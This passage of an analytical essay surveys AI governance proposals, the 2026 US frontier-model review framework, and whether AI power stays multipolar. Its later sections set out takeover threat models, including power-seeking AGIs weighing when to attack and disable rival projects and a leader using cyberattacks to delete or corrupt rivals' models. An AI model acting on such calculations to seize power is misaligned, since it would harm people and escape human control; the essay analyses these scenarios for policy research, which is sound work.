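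*How to Make the Future Better* would extend the principle to all major new laws and institutions, which would lapse unless people reauthorised them. MacAskill suggests that their terms might be measured in calendar years or in the amount of computation performed. The second measure would matter if AI sped up change, because a twenty-year term that seemed short when legislators wrote it might contain several centuries' worth of change.

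### Jefferson's nineteen years

The idea of laws that expire is much older than AI. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson concluded that one generation has no right to bind another, and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". He got the number from European mortality tables. As he explained in a later letter to Samuel Kercheval, a majority of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in about 19 years, and a new majority will have taken their place.

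Madison replied that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist. No country has adopted Jefferson's rule, but constitutions have usually lasted about as long as it would allow. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) studied the national constitutions of independent states since 1789 and found that they last 17 years on average. About half end by age 18, and only 19% reach 50.

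Few of them ended in the calm review that Jefferson wanted. A coup more than doubles the risk that a country will replace its constitution. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued one that suited him better. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela also replaced constitutions that constrained them, in 1993 and 1999, with ones that let them stay in office longer. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 and remained authoritarian for most of that time. Frequent replacement may therefore mean that no constitution can restrain a country's rulers, and it doesn't show that citizens have many options.

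The study does offer some support for Finnveden and colleagues' answer. Constitutions that were easy to amend had an estimated 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those that were hard to amend. Having an approved way to change the rules seems to make leaders and citizens less inclined to throw them out. But part of the difference arises because a constitution counts as surviving even if a country rewrites it through the official amendment procedure, as South Korea has done several times.

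Amending a constitution also tends to change it much less than replacing it does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. After a year of amendments, a constitution's features correlated at 0.98 with those it had before, while a replacement's correlated at only 0.53 with its predecessor's. An order that allowed amendments but never scheduled a full review might be peaceful and long-lived, yet leave its basic choices almost unchanged.

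Such a review would probably need to come early, because older constitutions tend to be replaced less often, which is a problem if one was meant to be temporary. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, Elkins reports that the yearly risk of replacement peaks when a constitution is about 15 years old and has fallen by roughly a quarter by age 50. Institutions grow up around old rules, and people get used to them. Elkins and colleagues regard this as mostly good, since stable democracies generally have durable constitutions, with France one of the few exceptions. They do not infer causation, because the same upheavals can bring down both a constitution and a democracy.

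### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Renewal can easily become routine. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a temporary three-year measure, and Parliament has kept renewing it ever since. In 1974, Parliament passed an emergency terrorism law with "Temporary Provisions" in its title, then renewed or re-enacted it for a quarter of a century before replacing it with a permanent one.

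American surveillance law had a more mixed history. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave 16 of its provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection that year and let the provision lapse in 2020.

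These are a few well-known laws, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work, but they do suggest when one is likely to. The 2006 deadline changed little, but the 2015 deadline came when the public had new information and an organised opposition was ready to use it. The deadline meant that the government needed the votes, when otherwise the opposition would have had to pass a new law against the government's wishes.

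How well a temporary arrangement works also depends on what happens if its members can't agree to renew it. Parliament can't let income tax lapse without losing much of the government's revenue, so the annual vote to renew it is hardly a choice. A temporary treaty that held back superintelligence would have the same weakness. Letting it expire might restart the race, so its members would probably renew it however badly the authority in charge had behaved. A better design would keep the ban on dangerous AI in force by default but let the authority's leadership, budget and other powers expire unless renewed.

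### Whether the holders would let go

The obvious objection to any temporary order is that the people who run it will want to keep it. Vargas did, and even the American negotiators of Intelsat tried to extend their temporary advantage.

This can happen even if the holders aren't greedy. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take something as strong as a world government, and that people living under it would come to see a static world of discussion as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could keep it going forever. Matolcsi's default deadlines are one remedy, since they require a supermajority to prolong the wait rather than to end it. But a society that still hadn't made up its mind would start settling the stars anyway.

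Elkins and colleagues describe how people can sometimes make leaders keep to a limit. Citizens and officials who want to resist a leader may stay quiet because they don't know whether anyone else will act. A written rule helps because everyone can see at the same time that the leader has broken it. Mexico has kept its presidents to one term under its constitution of 1917, which has enormous prestige, whereas few people were ready to defend Brazil's three-year-old constitution in 1937. An expiry date is about as clear a limit as a constitution can set. But a new, temporary order would resemble Brazil's constitution more than Mexico's, since it would have had little time to earn anyone's loyalty.

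Resistance by citizens and officials would also count for much less against a government with AI soldiers. But if AI systems can enforce a constitution permanently, they can presumably also enforce its expiry, by refusing to obey the interim authority after a set date. The founders would have to build this in while several parties could still insist on it and inspect the result. A coalition of mutually suspicious states could plausibly do that. A single victor could too, but would have little reason to, so the case for a temporary order is much stronger if power is still divided when the order begins.

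### Judging the track without the destination

MacAskill argues that a society can be on track even when nobody knows where it is going. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

The comparison works well for some of his conditions. Almost any good future requires that people survive and avoid a nuclear war, so a society that reduces those risks is making progress by nearly everyone's standards. The comparison works less well for wealth and technology, which would help a tyrant as much as anyone else. Someone who thinks the future will probably contain more suffering than happiness may not want humanity to become more capable at all.

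The formal definition doesn't remove the difficulty, because it relies on the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would assign, and no such observer is available. Two people with different ideas of a best feasible outcome could disagree about whether the same society had passed the 50% mark, and neither could prove the other wrong.

They might still agree about the process. People can test whether a system of debate tends to reach the truth by watching how it handles factual questions that are later settled. They can check whether critics of the government keep their jobs, whether minorities ever win an argument, and whether officials reverse policies that have failed. A society that does badly on these tests is unlikely to be heading toward anything its members would choose on reflection. Doing well is weaker evidence that a society is heading somewhere good, because it might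 settle factual questions well and still go wrong about values, where no later measurement shows who was right.

Another reader doubted that humanity could ever have such a discussion, arguing that even enlightened people can't agree on anything significant. This objection would be close to fatal if viatopia required everyone to converge on one answer. But a temporary order could also end with resources divided between groups that still disagree, as in Nozick's meta-utopia. The groups would need to agree only on how to divide the resources and keep the peace, though even that would be hard.

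## The case for preparing to regulate before committing to rules

Governments will have to make decisions about AI long before the world agrees on a temporary order. In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock advise them to spend heavily on learning how to regulate AI, but to hold off on strict rules until they are clearly needed. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that Winter directs.

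The case for preparing to regulate before committing to rules depends on four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, governments will inevitably oversee it to some degree because it will have military uses. Fourth, governments need years to learn to oversee it competently, so they can't wait until it arrives to start.

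Events supported the claim that governments would get involved. The Trump administration came to office promising to leave AI companies alone, but it forced one of them to withdraw its best models less than two months after the essay appeared.

### What governments would do now

Most of the proposals would help governments gather information. Transparency laws make companies publish their safety policies, so that academics and campaigners can check them. Reporting laws make companies send more sensitive details to an agency in private. Winter and Bullock think such reports burden companies very little. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies' policies were adequate and whether companies followed them.

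They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. A federal law could cover more people and more kinds of danger, including dangers from legal conduct. For example, when Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could discover thousands of serious software flaws, it would probably have been legal to release the model without warning anyone.

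Governments would test models themselves, pay for independent testers, and share what they learned with allies. They would set voluntary security standards for AI companies, because delaying a model's release doesn't keep it from a foreign spy who has already stolen it. They would also hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the British funding is far too low.

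They would set almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital governments spend on such measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the 5% chance that it helps would justify its cost a thousand times over.

How much to spend on a measure that may not work depends on how much it would achieve if it did. Suppose a successful measure would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. If it has a 5% chance of working, it is worth $5 billion on average. A $10 million programme would repay its cost 500 times over, but a $10 billion programme would recover only half. Someone who counts the whole long-term future would put the cost of the disaster much higher. Still, the argument that today's budgets are too small is much stronger than the argument for almost unlimited spending. Political capital is also scarcer than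 money, and a government that uses it up on preparation will have little left when it needs to pass a rule.

### Three rival approaches

Supporters of "permissionless innovation", such as the writer Adam Thierer, want governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. They can point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation probably kept people breathing coal smoke and may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. An American Enterprise Institute article argues that standards based on practitioners' experience keep adapting, while a licensing system can become a lasting barrier that protects established companies.

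Winter and Bullock reply that few people would apply this approach to nuclear weapons. The more powerful someone expects AI to become, the harder it is to argue that it needs no new law. They also warn that an unprepared government will probably regulate badly once it is frightened.

The precautionary principle is an argument against waiting to set rules. Its strictest form forbids anything that might be dangerous until somebody proves it safe, which would rule out almost any revolutionary technology. A better version holds that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs a large but finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway, and that AI might prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one. They cannot say which effect is larger, so they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

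This is the weakest step in the essay. Nobody could have observed a technology that wiped out humanity, so a good record so far is only limited evidence that the next technology will be safe. The precautionary principle keeps much of its force for irreversible mistakes.

Advocates of anticipatory governance want governments to predict problems and legislate before they arise. Winter and Bullock think governments are terrible at this. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. Congress's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight.

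But they also mention a success, the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century, although scientists hadn't yet established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They could tighten the limits later without negotiating a new treaty, and by 1992 the richer countries had agreed to end almost all production by 1996. So countries can sometimes commit to a goal early and leave the details open.

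### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on the motor car worried about the dust that cars threw up from unsealed roads. People had built cities around the car by the time they understood the smog and congestion it caused.

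Better testing and reporting would let governments learn about harms sooner, which would help with the first half of the dilemma. Trained staff and ready-made procedures would let them act faster once they knew, which would help with part of the second half. But regulators can also fail because the companies have become too powerful. An agency might know exactly what was wrong with an AI system that ran the country's hospitals and much of its army, yet be unable to make anyone replace it.

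Winter and Bullock note that regulation is path-dependent, so governments find it hard to change course after choosing an approach. That favors waiting, since an early mistake would last, but the technology and the companies behind it also become entrenched, which is a reason to hurry.

Suppose a legislature must choose between two rules and only one is right. If it chooses now, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it waits, it has a 90% chance of knowing which to choose, but by then the industry may be able to block any rule. The table shows the chance of ending up with the right rule.

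| Chance that the industry can block any rule later | Wait | Choose now, and keep any mistake | Choose now, and correct half of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 75% |

If mistakes are permanent, waiting is better unless the chance of a blockade exceeds 44%. If the legislature can correct half of its mistakes, that threshold falls to 17%. The case for holding back therefore depends on rules being harder to change than the industry they govern. Winter and Bullock give good reasons to think that rules are hard to change, but they don't compare rules with the industry. An industry strong enough to block a new rule might also block a correction, which makes acting early somewhat less attractive than it appears in the last column.

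The best solution may be an "if-then" rule, which a legislature passes now but which takes effect only when something specific happens. For example, a law might require outside approval for any model that can do most of an AI company's research without human help. Legislators could pass it while companies were still fairly weak and unsure which of them it would affect first, and regulators would apply it only after the danger had appeared. The difficulty is choosing a trigger that will still make sense by then.

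Preparing to regulate can itself lock in later choices. The European Union's AI Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and the regulator can't change that choice. It is now often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one and taken on all the duties that follow. Even a reporting form needs a definition of who must fill it in, and that definition tends to carry over into later rules.

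### What governments did in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security pointed out that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed it without a basis in statute anyway.

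Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The American public also lost access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

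The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't easily tell, because no published rule set out when the government would step in.

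Winter and Bullock could fairly cite the episode in their favour. The government acted seven weeks before its own test for dangerous models was due, which is the kind of improvisation they had warned about. Better-informed officials might have found a narrower remedy, or decided they didn't need one.

But the episode also counts against Winter and Bullock. They regard the power to test models as one of the least open to abuse, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government might use them to entrench itself. The Commerce Department didn't need new powers. Once it had shown it would use its existing ones, a voluntary request for early access became hard to refuse. Winter and Bullock would rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous agencies, which is little protection when the pressure comes from the White House. They also suggest limiting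 officials to AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but this wouldn't stop an official from misusing a lawful power.

The framework is still secret. Large companies have read it, but the government largely left out open-source developers, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish it, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation has posted. On 30 October, the government responded to a freedom-of-information request by withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page text of the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

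The White House has been more open about its Accord with six companies, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they agreed to form safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

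| Measure | Legal force | Main requirement | Can the public read the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release framework | Voluntary on paper | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal standards and board review | The main commitments |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Publish policies on catastrophic risk | Yes |
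| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | Write a safety framework and a report on each model, and give some documents to the regulator | Yes |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is scheduled to take effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them with fines.

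The essay's proposals fit the state and European measures best. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, Winter and Bullock's institute, has since said that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. He wants mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases. This would still be a way to gather information, but it would also be a binding rule, which shows how quickly preparation can become regulation.

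### One national rule or many

In 2025 Congress considered barring American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take the lead, but they want Congress to decide on a federal approach before it overrides the states. They say Congress had never blocked nearly all state laws on a new technology before passing its own. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so undoing a mistake might take a very long time.

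When states pass different laws, people can compare the results, much as they can across rival countries. But companies usually sell one product nationwide, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rule for everyone. States also copy one another's laws. The fifty states might therefore test only two or three distinct approaches.

Identical laws passed by several governments have an advantage over a single law, because no one government can repeal them all. The Biden administration's reporting rule depended on an executive order, and the government abandoned it after Trump revoked the order. No president could have repealed the laws of California, New York and the EU in the same way. Congress could override the state laws, but not the EU's. However, European officials have a harder time learning what the leading companies are doing, because most of those companies and their staff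 are in the United States.

A single national rule is better where one state's lax rules could endanger all the others. If 49 states required laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, a terrorist could order it from a laboratory in the fiftieth. A national minimum would close this gap and still let states experiment with stricter rules. A national maximum would prevent that experimentation, and it wouldn't protect anyone unless it also set standards of its own.

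Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different rules. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that democracies need compatible rules rather than identical ones. For example, several governments could accept the same safety report but reach their own conclusions about it.

### Fixed rules and delegated powers

A legislature can write the details of a rule into law or leave them to an agency. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. It was built on another model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock use this case to argue that agencies should define which models count as frontier models, since they can update a definition much faster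 than a legislature can.

Delegation also makes favouritism possible, because officials who can lower a threshold to catch a dangerous model can also adjust it to spare one company and burden another. American courts have also limited how much power Congress can delegate to agencies. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave only a narrow path for federal rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

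A law can combine the two approaches by letting an agency update technical tests and thresholds while fixing the agency's purpose, the penalties it can impose, and a company's right to challenge it in court. Flexibility is most useful for measuring danger, because the technology changes quickly. It is much less useful for deciding who may appeal or whether the public can see the rules, and an executive branch that wants to entrench itself would gain most from flexibility in those areas.

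The 2026 framework is nearly the opposite. The threshold is classified and officials can change it, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system may miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part. Such a framework can give the government a great deal of influence over cautious companies and still be too weak to stop a determined one.

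### Who gains from regulation

Regulation can reduce competition even when officials apply it fairly. Suppose a law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. If ten states each required separate paperwork at the same cost, the small company would spend twice its revenue on compliance. California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but this means a small company with a dangerous model faces lighter duties.

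Delays and secrecy also favour large companies. A month's wait inconveniences a company with several products on sale, but it could ruin a start-up that is running out of money. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can't design its product to satisfy them, and investors may prefer a rival that has seen them.

Discretion over releases also strengthens the executive. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block an AI company's revenue can extract concessions from it. These might start with safety and extend to what the model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if the rules were secret, the party denied access might never find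 out.

These two effects can reinforce each other. If regulation drives out smaller developers, a president has fewer companies to pressure, and the remaining companies have more to lose by resisting. They may even come to welcome a system that keeps new competitors away. So far, though, at least some seem to prefer predictable rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the administration's vetting plans had some people in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation.

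A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore be more willing to commit to some rules than *Radical Optionality* suggests. Waiting makes sense for detailed technical standards, which are likely to be wrong at first, but much less sense for limits on the government's own power to block a model, such as published criteria, a deadline for each decision and an appeal to an independent court. Legislators already know why they need those limits, and an administration that is used to acting without them will be less willing to accept them later.

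## Whether power stays spread out as AI improves

The four views differ first in their forecasts of whether power will stay spread out. Buterin's view and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* both depend on several developers and states staying roughly level, at least until good defences exist. Matolcsi expects one country or coalition to get far enough ahead to overrule the rest. People who design a temporary order can write fairer rules while power is still divided, and a government that waits to regulate is relying on nobody becoming too powerful for it to control in the meantime.

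### Leads and doubling times

Millidge argues that a leader in AI pulls away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over its closest rivals. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, which makes it 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is only 4 times as capable, and if it doubles once a year, about 1.4 times. In general, this ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

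| Lead | Doubling every month | Doubling every three months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 3 months | 8-fold | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 12 months | 4,096-fold | 16-fold | 2-fold |

If the doubling time stays constant, so does the gap between the leader and a rival six months behind. The gap grows if AI systems get faster at improving themselves. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. When the leader finishes its first doubling, the rival is only starting, so the gap is 2-fold. About five months later, the leader has doubled four times and the rival has not quite doubled once, so the gap is almost 9-fold. If doublings slow down instead, taking one month, then two, four and eight, the gap shrinks from 4-fold after seven months to 1.7-fold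 after fifteen.

Millidge leans towards the slower case. Each improvement in a model has tended to require doubling the resources that go into it. Training a successor also takes three to six months, so a company with a six-month lead might complete only one or two rounds of self-improvement before its rivals reached the same stage. He admits that this argument may depend too much on how AI companies work today, since an AI that could learn new skills without retraining might improve much faster.

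The real doubling time depends on what one measures. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models this length has doubled about every three and a half months, twice as fast as METR first estimated. At that pace, a six-month lead means about a 3.3-fold gap in task length. But METR cautions that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes, and it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Also, a model that can do tasks three times as long doesn't make its owner three times as powerful.

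### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a rival has to repeat everything the leader did, at the same speed. Rivals usually have an easier time, because they can study released models, read papers and hire the leader's staff. They can also steal models. If a rival's spy copies a model that the leader finished a month ago, a 64-fold gap immediately falls to 2-fold, although the rival still needs enough chips to run it.

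The supply of chips and electricity limits the leader too, because building a power station or a chip factory takes months or years, however clever an AI system is. But scarce chips can also make a lead more valuable, since a company with a slightly better model and ten times the hardware can run far more copies.

A large lead in capability also doesn't by itself give the leader control. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way to turn a short lead into dominance, because the leader might delete its rivals' models or quietly corrupt their training. Winning elections or cornering the market would probably take longer than the few months available.

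The rivals might also combine against the leader, as players do in strategy games. This is a good defence against a modest lead but almost useless against a huge one. If strength simply added up, it would take four equal rivals to match a leader four times as capable as each of them, and 64 to match a leader 64 times as capable.

Millidge therefore reaches the awkward conclusion that someone who thinks a single dominant AI would be disastrous has a reason to race, even with no hope of winning, because a close second leaves the winner less time to take over. He also notes that the security that stops a badly behaved AI from disabling its rivals would also protect dangerous AIs from a well-behaved one.

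### Attack, defence and delay

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a leader could disable its rivals before they had time to protect themselves. They imagine AGIs that seek power and pursue their own goals. The outcome depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and carry out, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AGI lags behind the first. The leader wins, and the world becomes unipolar, if

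attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second AGI is 15 days behind and needs three days to build its defences, the leader's attack succeeds if it takes ten days but fails if it takes 20. A rival that can defend exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses if it lags at all.

Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give them probability distributions. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, its probability is about 0.3%. They suspect the first case is closer to the truth, partly because attackers in cybersecurity often have the advantage. If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 90% chance that the defender has fixed a different flaw from the one the attacker found. But a defender with the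 resources to find all ten is safe, so heavy spending on both sides tends to help the defence.

An experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, supports their suspicion for one kind of software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that a freely downloadable model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from published fixes that had not yet reached users. The same method failed against Chrome. Breaking into a browser also falls far short of permanently disabling a rival's AI project, which would have backups, guards and possibly military protection.

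An AGI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is worth it if the chance of success exceeds (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20%. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −60, the chance would have to exceed 75%. If a failed attack were no worse than peace, any chance of success would be enough.

More rivals also help keep power spread out, but as with the three blocs discussed earlier, the protection comes largely from the differences between the rivals. A leader with an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating them all. If all five run similar software, though, one attack might work on all of them, which would keep the leader's chance close to 90%.

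Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a multipolar outcome becomes more likely if failed attacks leave the attacker worse off, if defenders get a head start with automated tools that find and fix flaws, and if an AGI can't be sure whether it is ahead. An AGI that might be in second place has more reason to defend itself, because a hidden leader could strike first. They also suggest limiting every project's resources and building AGIs that gain little from total victory. They don't clearly recommend increasing the number of AGI projects, because this would shorten the lags between projects but make it harder for humanity to refrain from building dangerous systems at all.

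The model has some large gaps. It assumes that a successful attack disables its target for good, and that a finished defence keeps out every later attack. It also assumes that the AGIs meet only once and can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption about bargaining by arguing that each AGI could hide its strength, and that the leading AGI would still gain by attacking after the other had made concessions. Their argument is weaker if AI systems can inspect each other's code, as Critch's work suggests they might. The model also leaves out the people and governments who would own the systems, and who may care more about avoiding a war than winning one.

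The speed of AI progress has no effect in the model either, since the time an AGI takes to develop appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Bostrom thought speed did matter. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have superintelligence three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that speed would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative strength, an assumption that seems much more realistic. So both the doubling time and the attack time need measuring, but there is much data only on the doubling time.

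### How close the developers are

Anyone can download open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models roughly limits how far behind a well-equipped state or company has to be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a broad index and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

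He found no steady trend in the lag. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and an earlier Kimi model was 95 days behind. If the leading companies were already pulling away from everyone else, these lags should be getting longer.

Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which Millidge considers the quickest route to dominance. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Some open models may therefore do better on tests their developers have seen than on new problems. If capability doubles every three and a half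 months, a three-month lag means a 1.8-fold gap and a ten-month lag means about a 7-fold gap.

The leading closed developers are closer together, and their order keeps changing. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Claude model tied at 53. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index that month. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the same index against Astra's 169. In Epoch AI's open-weight comparison, eight points correspond to about four months, so a five-point lead is perhaps two and a half months.

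These comparisons cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader tests each model for four months before releasing it and its rival tests for one, a public gap of two months means a real gap of five. Government review of new models, such as the 30-day review in the American framework, can add to the delay. The public figures are least reliable in the most important case, when a company wants to pull away, because that company would have good reason to keep its best model to itself.

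### Who has the chips

The five leading American developers had computing power of the same order of magnitude at the end of 2025, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates measure computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Estimated computing power, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
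| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 28% of the five developers' total, and any two of the next three combined had more than OpenAI. On these figures, a coalition could easily outmatch the leader.

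Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Anthropic rents some of it from SpaceX, a competitor. A developer that looks independent may therefore rely on a company that could cut off its access to computing power.

Computing power is heavily concentrated by country. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Each year the world adds about two and a half times as much new capacity as it did the year before. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years. Yet China's best open model is only three months behind the best American ones on Raschka's measure. Evidently a developer can match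 a leader's model with much less hardware, perhaps because imitating a model takes fewer resources than developing a new one.

China's success at catching up is good evidence for Millidge's side, but that success may not last. Chips matter for running AI systems as well as training them, and a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher.

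The leading companies might also capture a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, according to Epoch AI, which notes that they still leave much of the supply unused. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world made new chips. That limit would slow them down, but their larger share would also leave fewer chips for anyone trying to catch up.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

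The best evidence on self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff study its research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

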